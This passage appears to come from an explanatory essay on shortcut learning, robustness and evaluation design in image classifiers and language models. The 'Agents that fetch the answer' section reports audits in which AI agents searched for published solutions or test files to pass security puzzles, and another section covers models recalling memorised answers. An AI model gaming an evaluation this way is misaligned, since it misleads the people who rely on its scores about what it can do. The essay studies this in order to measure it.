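Gu and colleagues tried a related swap on 40 NEJM questions, replacing each picture with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3 to 51.7 per cent. A model that ignored the pictures would have kept its old answers and scored at most 16.7 per cent, so GPT-5 must have used the new picture in many cases. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some of its remaining errors may have arisen because the new pictures were harder to interpret.

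### A mammography trial with about 106,000 women

A clinical trial can show that a system helps patients even when nobody knows its strategy. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial from Sweden. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each examination. In the AI group, the software determined whether one or two radiologists would read each examination.

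Screening detected 80.5 per cent of cancers in the AI group and 73.8 per cent in the group without AI (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared, was 98.5 per cent in both groups. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years after the last one. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group.

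These rates correspond to about 82 and 93 interval cancers. The difference of 11 is smaller than the variation expected from chance, about √(82 + 93), or 13. The trial therefore showed that AI-supported screening was no worse on this outcome, but not that it was better. Combined with the detection percentages, the rates imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the other group. Most of the improvement in detection came from finding more cancers at screening, and it is less certain how many of the extra cancers would otherwise have caused harm.

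Because women were randomly assigned to AI-supported screening, the procedure itself is the best explanation for the higher detection rate. But the trial tested radiologists and software together, and does not show which image features the software used. If the software relied partly on an accidental cue that works in Sweden, the women there still benefited. A shortcut like the pneumonia classifier's would have helped little, because knowing which hospital took an image does not help a radiologist tell which of that hospital's patients has cancer.

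The trial gives weaker evidence about what would happen elsewhere. Random assignment made the two groups comparable, but women in other countries may differ from the Swedish women in the trial. A different make of scanner might produce images that the software handles badly, as the inverted films at Mount Sinai suggest. Cancer may also be more or less common elsewhere, which matters if the software uses a fixed threshold to decide which examinations need a second reader. The comparison with double reading does not apply where only one radiologist normally reads each examination.

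The benefit extended across age groups and breast densities. In women with extremely dense breasts, whose cancers are harder to see, screening detected 71.1 per cent of cancers with AI and 60 per cent without. This is evidence of robustness to these differences between patients, but not to a new scanner. A trial or careful monitoring at the new site could show whether the benefit carries over, and knowing the software's strategy would help predict the result.

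### Agents that fetch the answer

Agents, language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, can look up an answer during the task. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) audited 22 models on 23 security puzzles from past competitions. Each puzzle requires the solver to find a weakness in a practice system and recover a secret text as proof of success. Checking only this text does not show how the agent obtained it.

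Each model attempted every puzzle once under each of three sets of instructions. Another language model read the records of all the attempts, a program searched them for suspicious actions, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. Models were allowed to search for general techniques, but searching the web for published solutions or looking for the answer in the test's own files counted as cheating.

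When given no instruction about cheating, the models passed 210 of 506 attempts (41.5 per cent). The auditors found signs of cheating in 78 of these passes (37.1 per cent). Excluding those passes, the solve rate was 26.1 per cent. All but one of the models cheated at least once, and nearly all the cases involved web searches.

The auditors call this "cheating", although nobody had forbidden the searches in this condition. Looking up a known solution is often good practice in security work, but a pass obtained that way should not count as evidence that the model can solve new problems. The audit counted a pass as cheated if the agent searched for a solution at any point, whether or not the search helped.

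The other two conditions show that the solve rate can also understate what a model can do. In one, the models received an instruction to solve the puzzles legitimately. In the other, they received a stricter instruction with a list of forbidden actions and a threat of automatic failure.

| Model | No instruction: passes (clean) | Told to solve legitimately: passes (clean) | Threatened with failure: passes (clean) |
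|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 (8) | 20 (20) | 14 (14) |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 (2) | 11 (9) | 8 (7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 (15) | 17 (12) | 18 (17) |
| Grok 4.20 | 5 (2) | No valid run | 4 (1) |
| Average solve rate, all models | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |

Claude Opus 4.8 cheated in more than half of its passes when it had no instruction against cheating, but solved 20 puzzles cleanly when asked to. It had often looked up answers to puzzles that it could have solved. In Millière and Rathkopf's terms, its clean score without that instruction was a poor measure of its competence. Grok 4.20's few passes mostly involved cheating, even under the strictest instruction.

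Each model attempted each puzzle only once per condition, so small differences between models could be due to chance. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two runs of the same model could differ by about four puzzles by chance alone. Opus 4.8's gain of 12 clean solves is well above that.

### Why earlier audits found less

Earlier audits of the same collection of puzzles found much less cheating. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found it in about 0.3 per cent of logs in 2025. In April 2026, Stein, Brown and colleagues found it in 16 of 464 successful attempts (3.4 per cent).

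The July 2026 audit's figure of 37.1 per cent differs from CAISI's partly because it is a share of successful attempts, whereas CAISI reported a share of logs. The audit's 78 cheated passes are 15.4 per cent of all attempts, which is a fairer comparison with CAISI's figure. Stein and colleagues also used successful attempts as their base, so their 3.4 per cent is directly comparable with the audit's 37.1 per cent, and something else must explain that gap.

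The studies defined cheating differently. Stein and colleagues counted solutions obtained from public write-ups or by overwriting the test, whereas Kouremetis and colleagues counted any search that named the puzzle or its competition, and any attempt to find the answer in the test's files. The newer audit also covered more models, gave them web search tools and included a condition with no warning. Under its strictest instruction, only 5.9 per cent of passes involved cheating, which is close to the earlier figure. Warnings built into other test systems may therefore explain part of the gap, though nobody has checked this by running the new audit on the old logs.

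How often a model cheats also depends on the task. Kouremetis and colleagues cite a 2025 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which models exploited scoring flaws in 0.7 per cent of attempts at general tasks but more than 30 per cent of attempts at research engineering tasks.

### Recalled answers and renamed puzzles

An agent without web access may still remember a published solution from training, and its action log will show no suspicious search. In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) looked for such recall in 88 puzzles about working out what a compiled program does. The puzzles came from two public collections, the fairly easy picoCTF and the harder NYU-CTF.

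The researchers gave models only the description of each puzzle, without the program, and asked for the secret text. Claude Opus 4.7 exactly reproduced 2 of the 27 picoCTF answers (7.4 per cent). It could hardly have worked these out from the descriptions, so this is strong evidence of contamination. It also matched at least four consecutive characters in 25.9 per cent of the answers. This is weaker evidence, because answers often contain words related to the puzzle. No model exactly reproduced an NYU-CTF answer.

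In the agents' records for picoCTF, only 6 per cent of successful attempts included a step that exposed the program's structure, compared with 36 per cent of unsuccessful ones. This may be further evidence of recall, but many of these puzzles are easy enough to solve without a full analysis.

Benkraouda and colleagues then renamed the puzzles or paraphrased their descriptions, leaving the programs unchanged. They retested three models on the puzzles each had solved.

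| Model | picoCTF, renamed | picoCTF, paraphrased | NYU-CTF, renamed | NYU-CTF, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 100% | 92% | 92% |
| Codex (GPT-5.3) | 95% | 95% | 81% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 95% | 70% | 75% |

The models still solved most of the problems they had solved before, which suggests that they had done more than match a familiar name to a stored answer. Scores fell least on the collection where the models had recalled answers and most on the one where they had recalled almost none. If recall were the main cause of the losses, one would expect the opposite.

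Part of the fall may be due to chance, as with altered exam questions, because the researchers kept only puzzles that a model had solved once and did not rerun the originals. That part should be larger on NYU-CTF, where the three models had initially solved between 28 and 48 per cent of the puzzles, than on picoCTF, where they had solved more than 80 per cent. The numbers are also small, as Codex's losses on NYU-CTF correspond to three and two puzzles out of 16.

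## Training methods meant to prevent shortcuts

If a model's solution strategy determines its robustness, a training method that changes the strategy should also change the robustness. Researchers compare such methods with ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation, which minimises the average loss over all the examples. Most of the methods for image classifiers are from 2019 to 2023, so their scores are out of date, although researchers still use several of the methods as baselines in 2026.

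### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation needs training data from at least two environments, such as different hospitals, with each example's environment recorded. Arjovsky and colleagues reasoned that a core feature relates to the answer in the same way in every environment, while the reliability of an accidental cue tends to vary. Their method therefore searches for an internal representation on which a single final classifier is the best possible in every environment.

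Finding the best classifier for each environment at every training step would be too slow. The practical version multiplies the network's output Φ by a dummy number *w*, fixed at 1, and checks whether a different *w* would have lowered the loss in any environment. It minimises

Σ<sub>e</sub> [ *R*<sub>e</sub>(Φ) + λ (d*R*<sub>e</sub>(*w*Φ)/d*w*)² ],

where *R*<sub>e</sub> is the average loss in environment *e*, the derivative is taken at *w* = 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

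In Colored MNIST, a rule that predicts from colour with 85 per cent confidence, the best level for the pooled data, is overconfident in the training set where colour is right 80 per cent of the time and underconfident in the one where it is right 90 per cent of the time. With the logistic loss, its derivatives in the two sets are about 0.087 and −0.087. A rule that predicts from shape with 75 per cent confidence has derivatives of zero, but its total loss over the two sets is higher, at 1.12 against 0.85. The colour rule's squared derivatives add up to only 0.015, so the shape rule has the lower penalised loss only if λ is above about 19.

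The network trained this way scored 66.9 per cent on the test with reversed colours, compared with 17.1 per cent after ordinary training. Its training accuracy was lower, at 70.8 rather than 87.4 per cent, as one would expect if it had largely stopped using colour. Arjovsky and colleagues could guarantee such results only for linear models, and the number of sufficiently different environments required grows with the size of the model. They had no proof for non-linear networks, though two environments were enough in this experiment.

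### Protecting the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) needs a group label on every training example. A group combines an answer with a value of the suspected cue, so the designers must already suspect the right cue. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tested the method on Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting photographs of water birds and land birds onto water or land backgrounds. The background usually matches the bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a water bird on land, so they hardly affect the average loss.

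Group DRO minimises the largest of the groups' average losses:

1. It gives every group the same weight.
2. It picks a group at random, then an example from that group, and computes the example's loss ℓ.
3. It multiplies the group's weight by e^(ηℓ), where η is a step size, and rescales all the weights to add up to 1.
4. It adjusts the network along the example's gradient, multiplied by the group's weight.

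A group with high losses thus gains influence until the network does better on it.

| Training on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, usual settings | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Group DRO, usual settings | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty on large weights | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Ordinary, best settings found | 97.0% | 63.7% |
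| All groups sampled equally often, best settings found | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO, best settings found | 93.5% | 91.4% |

With the usual settings, the networks classified every training image correctly, including the 56 exceptions, so the loss was close to zero in every group and group DRO had almost nothing to improve. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces in which hair colour correlates with gender, group DRO did no better than ordinary training under these settings. A strong penalty on large weights stopped the networks from memorising the exceptions. Ordinary training then gave up accuracy on the rare groups, while group DRO had to find a rule that worked for them. This fits the margin argument of Puli and colleagues, in which a model follows the shortcut and memorises the cases where the shortcut fails.

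Sampling the four groups with equal probability achieved most of group DRO's gain on Waterbirds, so the group labels probably matter more there than the worst-case objective. On a task that requires judging how two sentences relate, however, equal sampling slightly lowered worst-group accuracy, from 66.4 to 64.8 per cent, while group DRO raised it to 77.7 per cent.

### A feature the network had learned but did not use

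A network that misclassifies water birds pictured over land may never have learned what water birds look like, or it may have learned this but relied more on the background. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) separated these explanations by testing ordinarily trained networks on the same birds against a plain grey background.

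| Training images | Worst-group accuracy with backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The networks recognised the birds almost as well as a network trained on images without backgrounds, even when every training image showed the bird on its usual background.

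In one method, researchers keep the trained network but replace its last layer, which weighs the features to produce an answer. They fit the new layer to a small set of images with equal numbers from every group, under a penalty that favours using few features. They do this ten times with different balanced subsets and average the resulting weights. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent, slightly above group DRO, while average accuracy fell from 98.1 to 94.2 per cent.

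This is an unusually clean test of strategy because only the weighting of the features changed. However, the networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which may have supplied much of their knowledge of birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a digit above a harder picture. Some of these networks misclassified every image in the worst group, yet a simple classifier could still identify the picture's class from their internal features. It was accurate except when the digit had matched the label in every training image and the picture was as hard to classify as a car or a truck. A network can therefore rely completely on a simple feature and still have learned the harder one.

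Last-layer re-training has limits outside such benchmarks. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied it to medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it could improve performance on the worst group but left the models susceptible to spurious cues.

### Training several predictors that disagree

Diversification does not need group labels. It trains several predictors that all fit the training data but differ on a second, unlabelled set, in the hope that one of them uses the core feature. For *K* predictors *h*<sub>1</sub> to *h*<sub>K</sub>, the objective is

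Σ<sub>i</sub> *L*(*h*<sub>i</sub>) + α × (average agreement between pairs on the unlabelled data),

where *L* is the training loss and α sets how strongly the method rewards disagreement. Afterwards someone has to choose a predictor, for instance with a few labelled test examples. The cue must also be less reliable in the unlabelled data than in training, since otherwise a predictor that uses the core feature would not disagree with one that uses the cue.

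Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) examined two such methods in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. D-BAT rewards classifiers for disagreeing on every unlabelled example, which works best if the shortcut cue is always wrong on those examples. DivDis rewards them for making statistically independent predictions, which works best if the cue is right half the time. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the unlabelled data did not suit the method.

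They also proved that diversity alone is not enough. For *n* unlabelled examples with two possible answers, there can be 2*n* − 1 predictors of which no two agree on more than half the examples and none is right on more than half. Suppose there are four images and the right answer to each is A. These seven predictors meet the conditions:

AABB, ABAB, ABBA, BBAA, BABA, BAAB, BBBB

A large enough network can give any of these sets of answers and still fit the training data perfectly, so finding a useful predictor depends on something else, in practice the network's design and pretraining. On two datasets, one of them a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird in training, using the second-best network instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. With D-BAT's second-best network, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 57.1 per cent with either two or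 five predictors.

### Broader training data

A more direct approach is to add training examples in which the cue varies. Langosco and colleagues did this by moving the coin in 2 per cent of CoinRun's training levels. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes random alterations of training images, such as colour shifts, as a way of removing features. The network learns to ignore the features that designers vary, which helps if the shortcut is one of them.

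Repainted photographs can test whether a model's strategy and its robustness change together. Kirichenko and colleagues compared four versions of ResNet-50. The first column of results shows how often each version classified images by the object's shape when shape and texture conflicted, and the other columns show accuracy.

| Training images | Chose shape | Ordinary photographs | Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | Distorted photographs |
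|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 21.4% | 76.0% | 23.8% | 39.8% |
| Repainted photographs | 81.4% | 60.3% | 26.9% | 38.1% |
| Both | 34.7% | 74.6% | 27.6% | 45.7% |
| Both, then photographs only | 20.5% | 76.8% | 25.6% | 42.3% |

The second network relied most on shape, yet it did slightly worse than the ordinary one on distorted photographs. The fourth chose shape no more often than the ordinary network but handled both kinds of altered picture better. Varied training data can therefore improve robustness without a matching increase in measured reliance on shape. The link that Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues drew between shape and robustness looks weaker than their results suggested.

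### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for coping with new domains, but had tested them with different networks, data and ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ordinary training with eight special methods under the same conditions, using DomainBed, a test bed of seven image collections, each divided into domains such as photographs and sketches. They trained networks with each method on all the domains but one and tested them on the one left out, trying 20 random settings each time. Across three repetitions of the whole study, they trained 45,900 networks.

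The table gives average accuracy for ordinary training, the two methods described above, and CORAL, which makes the features' averages and correlations match across domains.

| Method | All seven collections, settings chosen on training domains | Colored MNIST, settings chosen on training domains | All seven collections, settings chosen on the test domain | Colored MNIST, settings chosen on the test domain |
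|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 52.0% | 68.9% | 58.5% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 66.0% | 51.8% | 69.2% | 70.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 52.0% | 68.4% | 61.2% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 51.7% | 69.1% | 57.6% |

When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings on the training domains, CORAL, the best of the special methods, beat ordinary training by only 0.2 points. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four of the collections. They attribute this to a larger network, random alterations of the images and careful tuning.

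In the Colored MNIST columns, invariant risk minimisation helped only when the researchers chose settings using the test domain, which a designer would not have. A network that uses colour scores higher on held-back pictures from the training domains, so choosing settings by that score favours the shortcut that the penalty was meant to remove. The group DRO result is weak evidence about the method's performance on Waterbirds, because DomainBed treated each domain as a group and used no labels for the suspected cue.

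Researchers who replied disagreed about what this meant. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization Analysis via Influence Function*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021) argued that a few held-out domains can give the wrong ranking. In their Colored MNIST experiment, ordinary training beat invariant risk minimisation on every domain they held out, but did worse over the full range of possible colourings. In *Finding lost DG*, Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022) attributed the differences between methods to how complex a model each one allows. They recommended ordinary training with regularisation, and choosing the regularisation strength by leaving out one training domain at a time.

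Another possibility is that the training methods did not change the networks as intended. In *OOD-Probe*, Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022) trained simple classifiers on the internal features of networks from 22 DomainBed methods. These classifiers could usually identify an image's domain, so the methods had not fully removed domain information. In that case, a null result is weak evidence against the idea of invariance. But last-layer retraining showed that a network can hold information without using it, so these networks may not have relied on the domain information.

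How well these methods work may also depend on the kind of task. In *Towards Out of Distribution Generalization for Problems in Mechanics*, Yuan, Park and Lejeune (2022) trained networks to predict the energy stored in stretched materials. Invariant risk minimisation and two related methods beat ordinary training in most cases.

### Comparisons in 2025 and 2026

Ordinary training remains hard to beat. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) calls its success a persistent puzzle and cites a 2025 result in which ERM++, a better-tuned version, outperformed all recent special methods on DomainBed. According to *What's in a Latent?* (2025), ERM++ improves on standard training by 4.2 points on PACS and 3.7 on TerraIncognita, a collection of wildlife photographs. Papers on new special methods still report gains, but these are often small. *Gradient-Guided Annealing for Domain Generalization*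 (2025) reports beating the previous best results by 0.7 points on PACS and 1.8 on TerraIncognita.

*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* proves that pooling the data is suboptimal when the relation between input and answer differs between domains, as in Colored MNIST with its colours swapped. It also proves that a predictor given the domain can do better.

The benchmarks may have become too easy. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that the benchmarks' domains are not well separated, and that CLIP does well on them without further training, possibly because its training data included similar or identical pictures. For a model trained on much of the web, a sketch of a dog is hardly out of distribution. CLIP's high score may reflect the breadth of its data, and does not show that it would do well on an unfamiliar kind of picture.

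Waterbirds is also still in use. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts competing methods by whether they need group labels in training, only in the validation data used to choose settings, or not at all. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) adds a harder test by altering the images within the rare groups. Group DRO guards against changes in how common each group is, but not against changes in what its members look like.

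### Examples whose gradients promote shortcuts

For language models, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed a method that judges each training example by its gradient, the adjustment it would make to the model. They compute two quantities:

- *A*, the cosine of the angle between the example's gradient and the average gradient of a separate validation set. It is 1 if they point the same way and negative if they conflict.
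- *R*, the share of the example's gradient that comes from the final answer and not from the reasoning steps before it.

With the settings they used, the shortcut score is

*S* = max(0, 0.3 − *A*) + max(0, *R* − 0.5),

and the example's loss gets a weight of e^(−3*S*). If *A* is 0.1 and *R* is 0.8, for instance, *S* is 0.5 and the example counts for about 22 per cent of its normal weight.

The second part of the method, gradient surgery, changes the direction of the adjustment. It halves the answer's contribution where *R* is high. Where *A* is low, it removes the part of the gradient that lies along the validation gradient. This makes sense when the two gradients conflict, but when *A* is between 0 and 0.3, the removed part would have helped.

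Cao and colleagues tested the method on three artificial yes-or-no tasks. In one, the model must judge whether two numbers add up to at least 10, and the shortcut is to check whether the first number is at least 5. The training data followed the shortcut in 70 per cent of examples and the true rule in the rest. On questions where the two rules conflict, ordinary training averaged 19.4 per cent across the tasks, and the full method averaged 87.9 per cent. The best competing method, which discards examples that the model finds too easy, averaged 54.6 per cent. Reweighting alone and surgery alone each averaged about 40 per cent.

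The gain is large, but the model had only 3.2 million parameters, far fewer than any language model in general use. The method also had 500 validation examples that all followed the true rule. The comparison included group DRO and invariant risk minimisation but not last-layer retraining, which would have learned from such examples directly. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the gradient analysis and how much from having those examples.

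### Rewarding answers or reasoning steps

Another remedy for language models is to reward the reasoning steps as well as the final answer. Suppose a model is asked to calculate 12 − 4 + 6, and writes 12 − 4 = 9 and then 9 + 6 = 14. The answer is right because the two mistakes cancel out. Rewarding only the final answer reinforces both mistakes, whereas rewarding each correct step reinforces neither. Rewarding steps is more expensive because a person, a program or another model has to judge each one.

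In the small models that Chen and colleagues tested, supervising the steps hardly changed scores under the usual rules of arithmetic but raised them by about 15 to 30 points when a rule changed. An ordinary test would therefore have shown almost none of this benefit.

Supervising steps does not help if a shortcut also produces the correct step. In the planted-shortcut study by Yang and colleagues, copying an earlier number gave the right final step in every training problem, and the chain-of-thought models learned to copy. A model may also write correct steps that it did not use to reach its answer, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it described carrying the 1 in an addition problem. A judge who sees only the text would reward that explanation.

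### What the data cannot settle

Underspecification limits all these methods. When two features predict the same label in every training example, as location and shape did for the stars and moons, a better training objective cannot identify the one the designers want, because the data contain no information about which one they intended.

Training examples in which the shortcut cue doesn't match the label provide the information a model needs to avoid the shortcut, and a few can be enough. The Waterbirds dataset has 56 water birds on land, and last-layer retraining needs only a small balanced set. Methods that train without group labels often still use them to choose their settings, and Kirichenko and colleagues note that nearly all methods in this field do so.

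Without such examples, a method needs an assumption. Invariant risk minimisation assumes that the shortcut's reliability varies between the training environments. If colour had matched the label 85 per cent of the time in both training sets of Colored MNIST, the colour rule would have had no penalty and a lower loss than the shape rule, so the method would have selected the colour rule however large λ was. Ye and colleagues accept that the only alternative to such an assumption is to collect data from more domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call these assumptions untestable, since the training data cannot show whether a relation that held in every training domain will hold in a new one.

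## Designing tests that tell strategies apart

No training method can guarantee that a model learns the intended rule, so someone has to find out afterwards which rule it did learn. The following procedure works for most tasks:

1. List the strategies that could have produced the score. Include answer lookup, at least one accidental cue and at least one partly correct rule.
2. Find questions to which these strategies give different answers.
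3. Before testing, write down the answer that each strategy would give, including the wrong answers.
4. Add control questions that are about as hard but on which the strategies agree.
5. Ask every question several times, including the original ones, and compare the answers with the predictions. If no strategy fits, one is missing from the list.

### Which day is 14 March?

Suppose a language model without a calendar or other tools scores 98 per cent on questions like "The finance committee met on 12 March 2019. Which day of the week was that?" The questions come from the minutes of several committees between 2001 and 2025. Each committee always meets on the same weekday, and the finance committee meets on Tuesdays.

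At least four strategies could produce this score. The model may have stored the weekdays of recent dates, or it may infer the weekday from the committee's name. It may count from a known date and add a leap day every four years, or it may use the full calendar rule, under which a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The year 2000 was a leap year, but 1900 was not and 2100 will not be, so the four-year rule works from March 1900 to February 2100. A rule that ignored leap years would get most of the original questions wrong, so the score rules it out.

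The table gives the predictions for five questions about the finance committee, assuming that the stored dates end before 2089.

| Date | Right answer | Stored weekdays | Committee's name | Four-year rule | Full rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March 2019 | Tuesday | Tuesday | Tuesday | Tuesday | Tuesday |
| 14 March 2019 | Thursday | Thursday | Tuesday | Thursday | Thursday |
| 14 March 2089 | Monday | No entry | Tuesday | Monday | Monday |
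| 14 March 2105 | Saturday | No entry | Tuesday | Sunday | Saturday |
| 14 March 2025, if 2024 had not been a leap year | Thursday | Friday | Tuesday | Friday | Friday, unless the solver adapts the rule |

As with the pictures of cats with elephant skin, the wrong answers are as useful as the right ones. A model that uses the four-year rule will be exactly one day late for every date from March 2100 to February 2200. A model guessing at random would have a 1 in 7⁵ (1 in 16,807) chance of being one day late five times in a row. The question about 2089 is the control because it needs almost as long a count as the one about 2105. A model that gets 2089 right but is one day late for 2105 probably has the wrong rule for leap years, not just trouble with long counts.

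The procedure can only distinguish strategies that the tester has thought of. A model may also combine them, for instance by recalling the weekday of a famous date and counting from there. Access to the weights can help, but a measure such as the Circuit Alignment Score only ranks models by expected robustness and does not identify the strategy each one uses.

### What makes a good OOD test

Geirhos and colleagues propose three conditions for a good out-of-distribution test. The new data must differ clearly from the training data, whether or not a person would notice; the test must have a well-defined intended solution; and most current models must struggle with it. To check the first condition, they suggest training a classifier to tell the old examples from the new ones, because it can succeed only if the two sets differ.

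The question about 2105 meets the first two conditions, and it meets the third if most other models available at the time get it wrong. Geirhos and colleagues include the third condition because researchers have limited time and most conceivable tests are uninteresting. That makes sense for a public benchmark, but someone checking one particular model should ask about 2105 even if most other models get it right.

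The third condition also means that tests become outdated. Researchers designed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of common-sense questions, to avoid the shortcuts that an open conversation allows. When language models began to do suspiciously well on it, researchers re-examined the questions and found more shortcuts than the designers had expected.

A test can meet all three conditions without separating any strategies. ImageNet-A, for example, is hard because it consists of natural photographs that several leading models consistently misclassified, but testers cannot tell from a failure what caused it. ObjectNet is more informative because it controls for background, rotation and viewpoint, so testers can separate their effects.

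### Withholding part of the question

A partial-input baseline is a system's score when the tester withholds something the task needs, as when medical models were tested without their images. In the committee questions, the tester would delete the date. Guessing would then score about 14 per cent, so a score near 98 per cent would mean that the answer can be predicted from the committee's name.

Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar finding about BERT, which seemed able to follow arguments. In the data set researchers used to test it, checking for the word "not" was enough to beat guessing. Once the researchers removed such cues, BERT did no better than chance.

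A high baseline shows that a cue is available, but only a conflict question, like the one about Thursday 14 March 2019, can show whether a model follows it. A test with a low baseline can still contain shortcuts, because some shortcuts need the whole input. For example, the word-overlap rule that HANS tests for compares two sentences, so withholding either one would hide the rule.

### Contrast sets and CheckList

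Contrast sets, introduced in 2020, test a model with small changes whose effect on the answer is known. People who know the data well edit existing test questions, usually so that the right answer changes. For example, changing "Which date follows 28 February 2023?" to "Which date follows 28 February 2024?" changes the answer from 1 March to 29 February. A model that relies on the general look of the question will tend to give the same answer to both.

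CheckList, by Ribeiro and colleagues, replaces a single score with a table of abilities and types of test. Some tests are very simple questions about one ability. Others change the input in a way that should not affect the answer, such as replacing "finance committee" with "sports committee", or in a way that should shift the answer in a known direction, such as making the date a day later. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) cites CheckList as an alternative to reporting only overall performance.

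Both methods depend on people to think of the right changes. Contrast sets also stay close to the original questions, so edits to dates in 2019 would never expose the four-year rule. Templates like those of GSM-Symbolic and MemoReason produce many more variants, but someone still has to decide what each template varies.

### Asking for the rule

A tester can also ask the solver to state its rule. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, did this with ConceptARC, a collection of 480 puzzles designed to be easy for people. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The models received each grid as a table of numbers representing colours, and gave both the finished grid and the rule.

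In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead proposed finding the colours that occur least often, sorting their code numbers and returning the second smallest. This rule fitted the examples and happened to give the right answer. The researchers classified such rules as unintended, and rules that did not fit the examples as wrong.

| Solver | Correct grids | Correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
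|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | About 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | About 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | About 19% |
| People | 73% | About 7% |

Judged by accuracy alone, o3 would therefore have seemed to solve these puzzles about as people do. The difference between o3 and people is less certain than it appears in the table, because the researchers could not classify about 19 per cent of the rules behind people's correct answers. If all of those rules were unintended or wrong, the human figure would rise to 26 per cent. People also saw the grids as pictures, so they had no code numbers to sort.

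When the models received pictures too, accuracy instead understated how often they found the intended rule. With pictures, o3 stated that rule for 40.0 per cent of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2 per cent, because it often failed to apply the rule it had found.

A stated rule may not be the one that produced the answer, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1. In the cases the researchers checked, the rule matched the grid more than 90 per cent of the time. This is reassuring, but a model could still reach an answer one way and then find a rule that fits it. The rule can also vary between attempts. When the researchers ran each model three times on 48 of the puzzles, its rule fell into the same class all three times in only about 55 per cent of the cases they could compare, so one attempt is not enough to establish a model's strategy, even for a single puzzle.

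### Defining a concept and using it

A model that can state a rule may still be unable to use it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that we accept a good definition as evidence that a person understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will both define and write haikus incorrectly, so a correct definition rules out this misunderstanding.

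To state this formally, let *f*\* be the correct interpretation of a concept and *F*<sub>h</sub> the set of interpretations that people might have. A set of questions *S* is a keystone if it is a smallest set for which

*f* ∈ *F*<sub>h</sub> and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for all *x* in *S* together imply *f* = *f*\*.

A person who answers all the questions in *S* correctly must therefore understand the concept correctly. The same inference holds for language models if they can misunderstand the concept only in the ways people do. Mancoridis and colleagues use the term "potemkin understanding" for a model that answers the keystone questions correctly but misapplies the concept elsewhere.

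"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports tests of seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. After a correct definition, they failed 40 per cent of the time when they had to produce an example under given constraints, and equally often when they had to edit one. They were wrong about 27 per cent of the time when recognising examples, which the paper reports as 55 per cent because it doubles the figure so that guessing counts as 100 per cent. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then recognised that the word did not rhyme.

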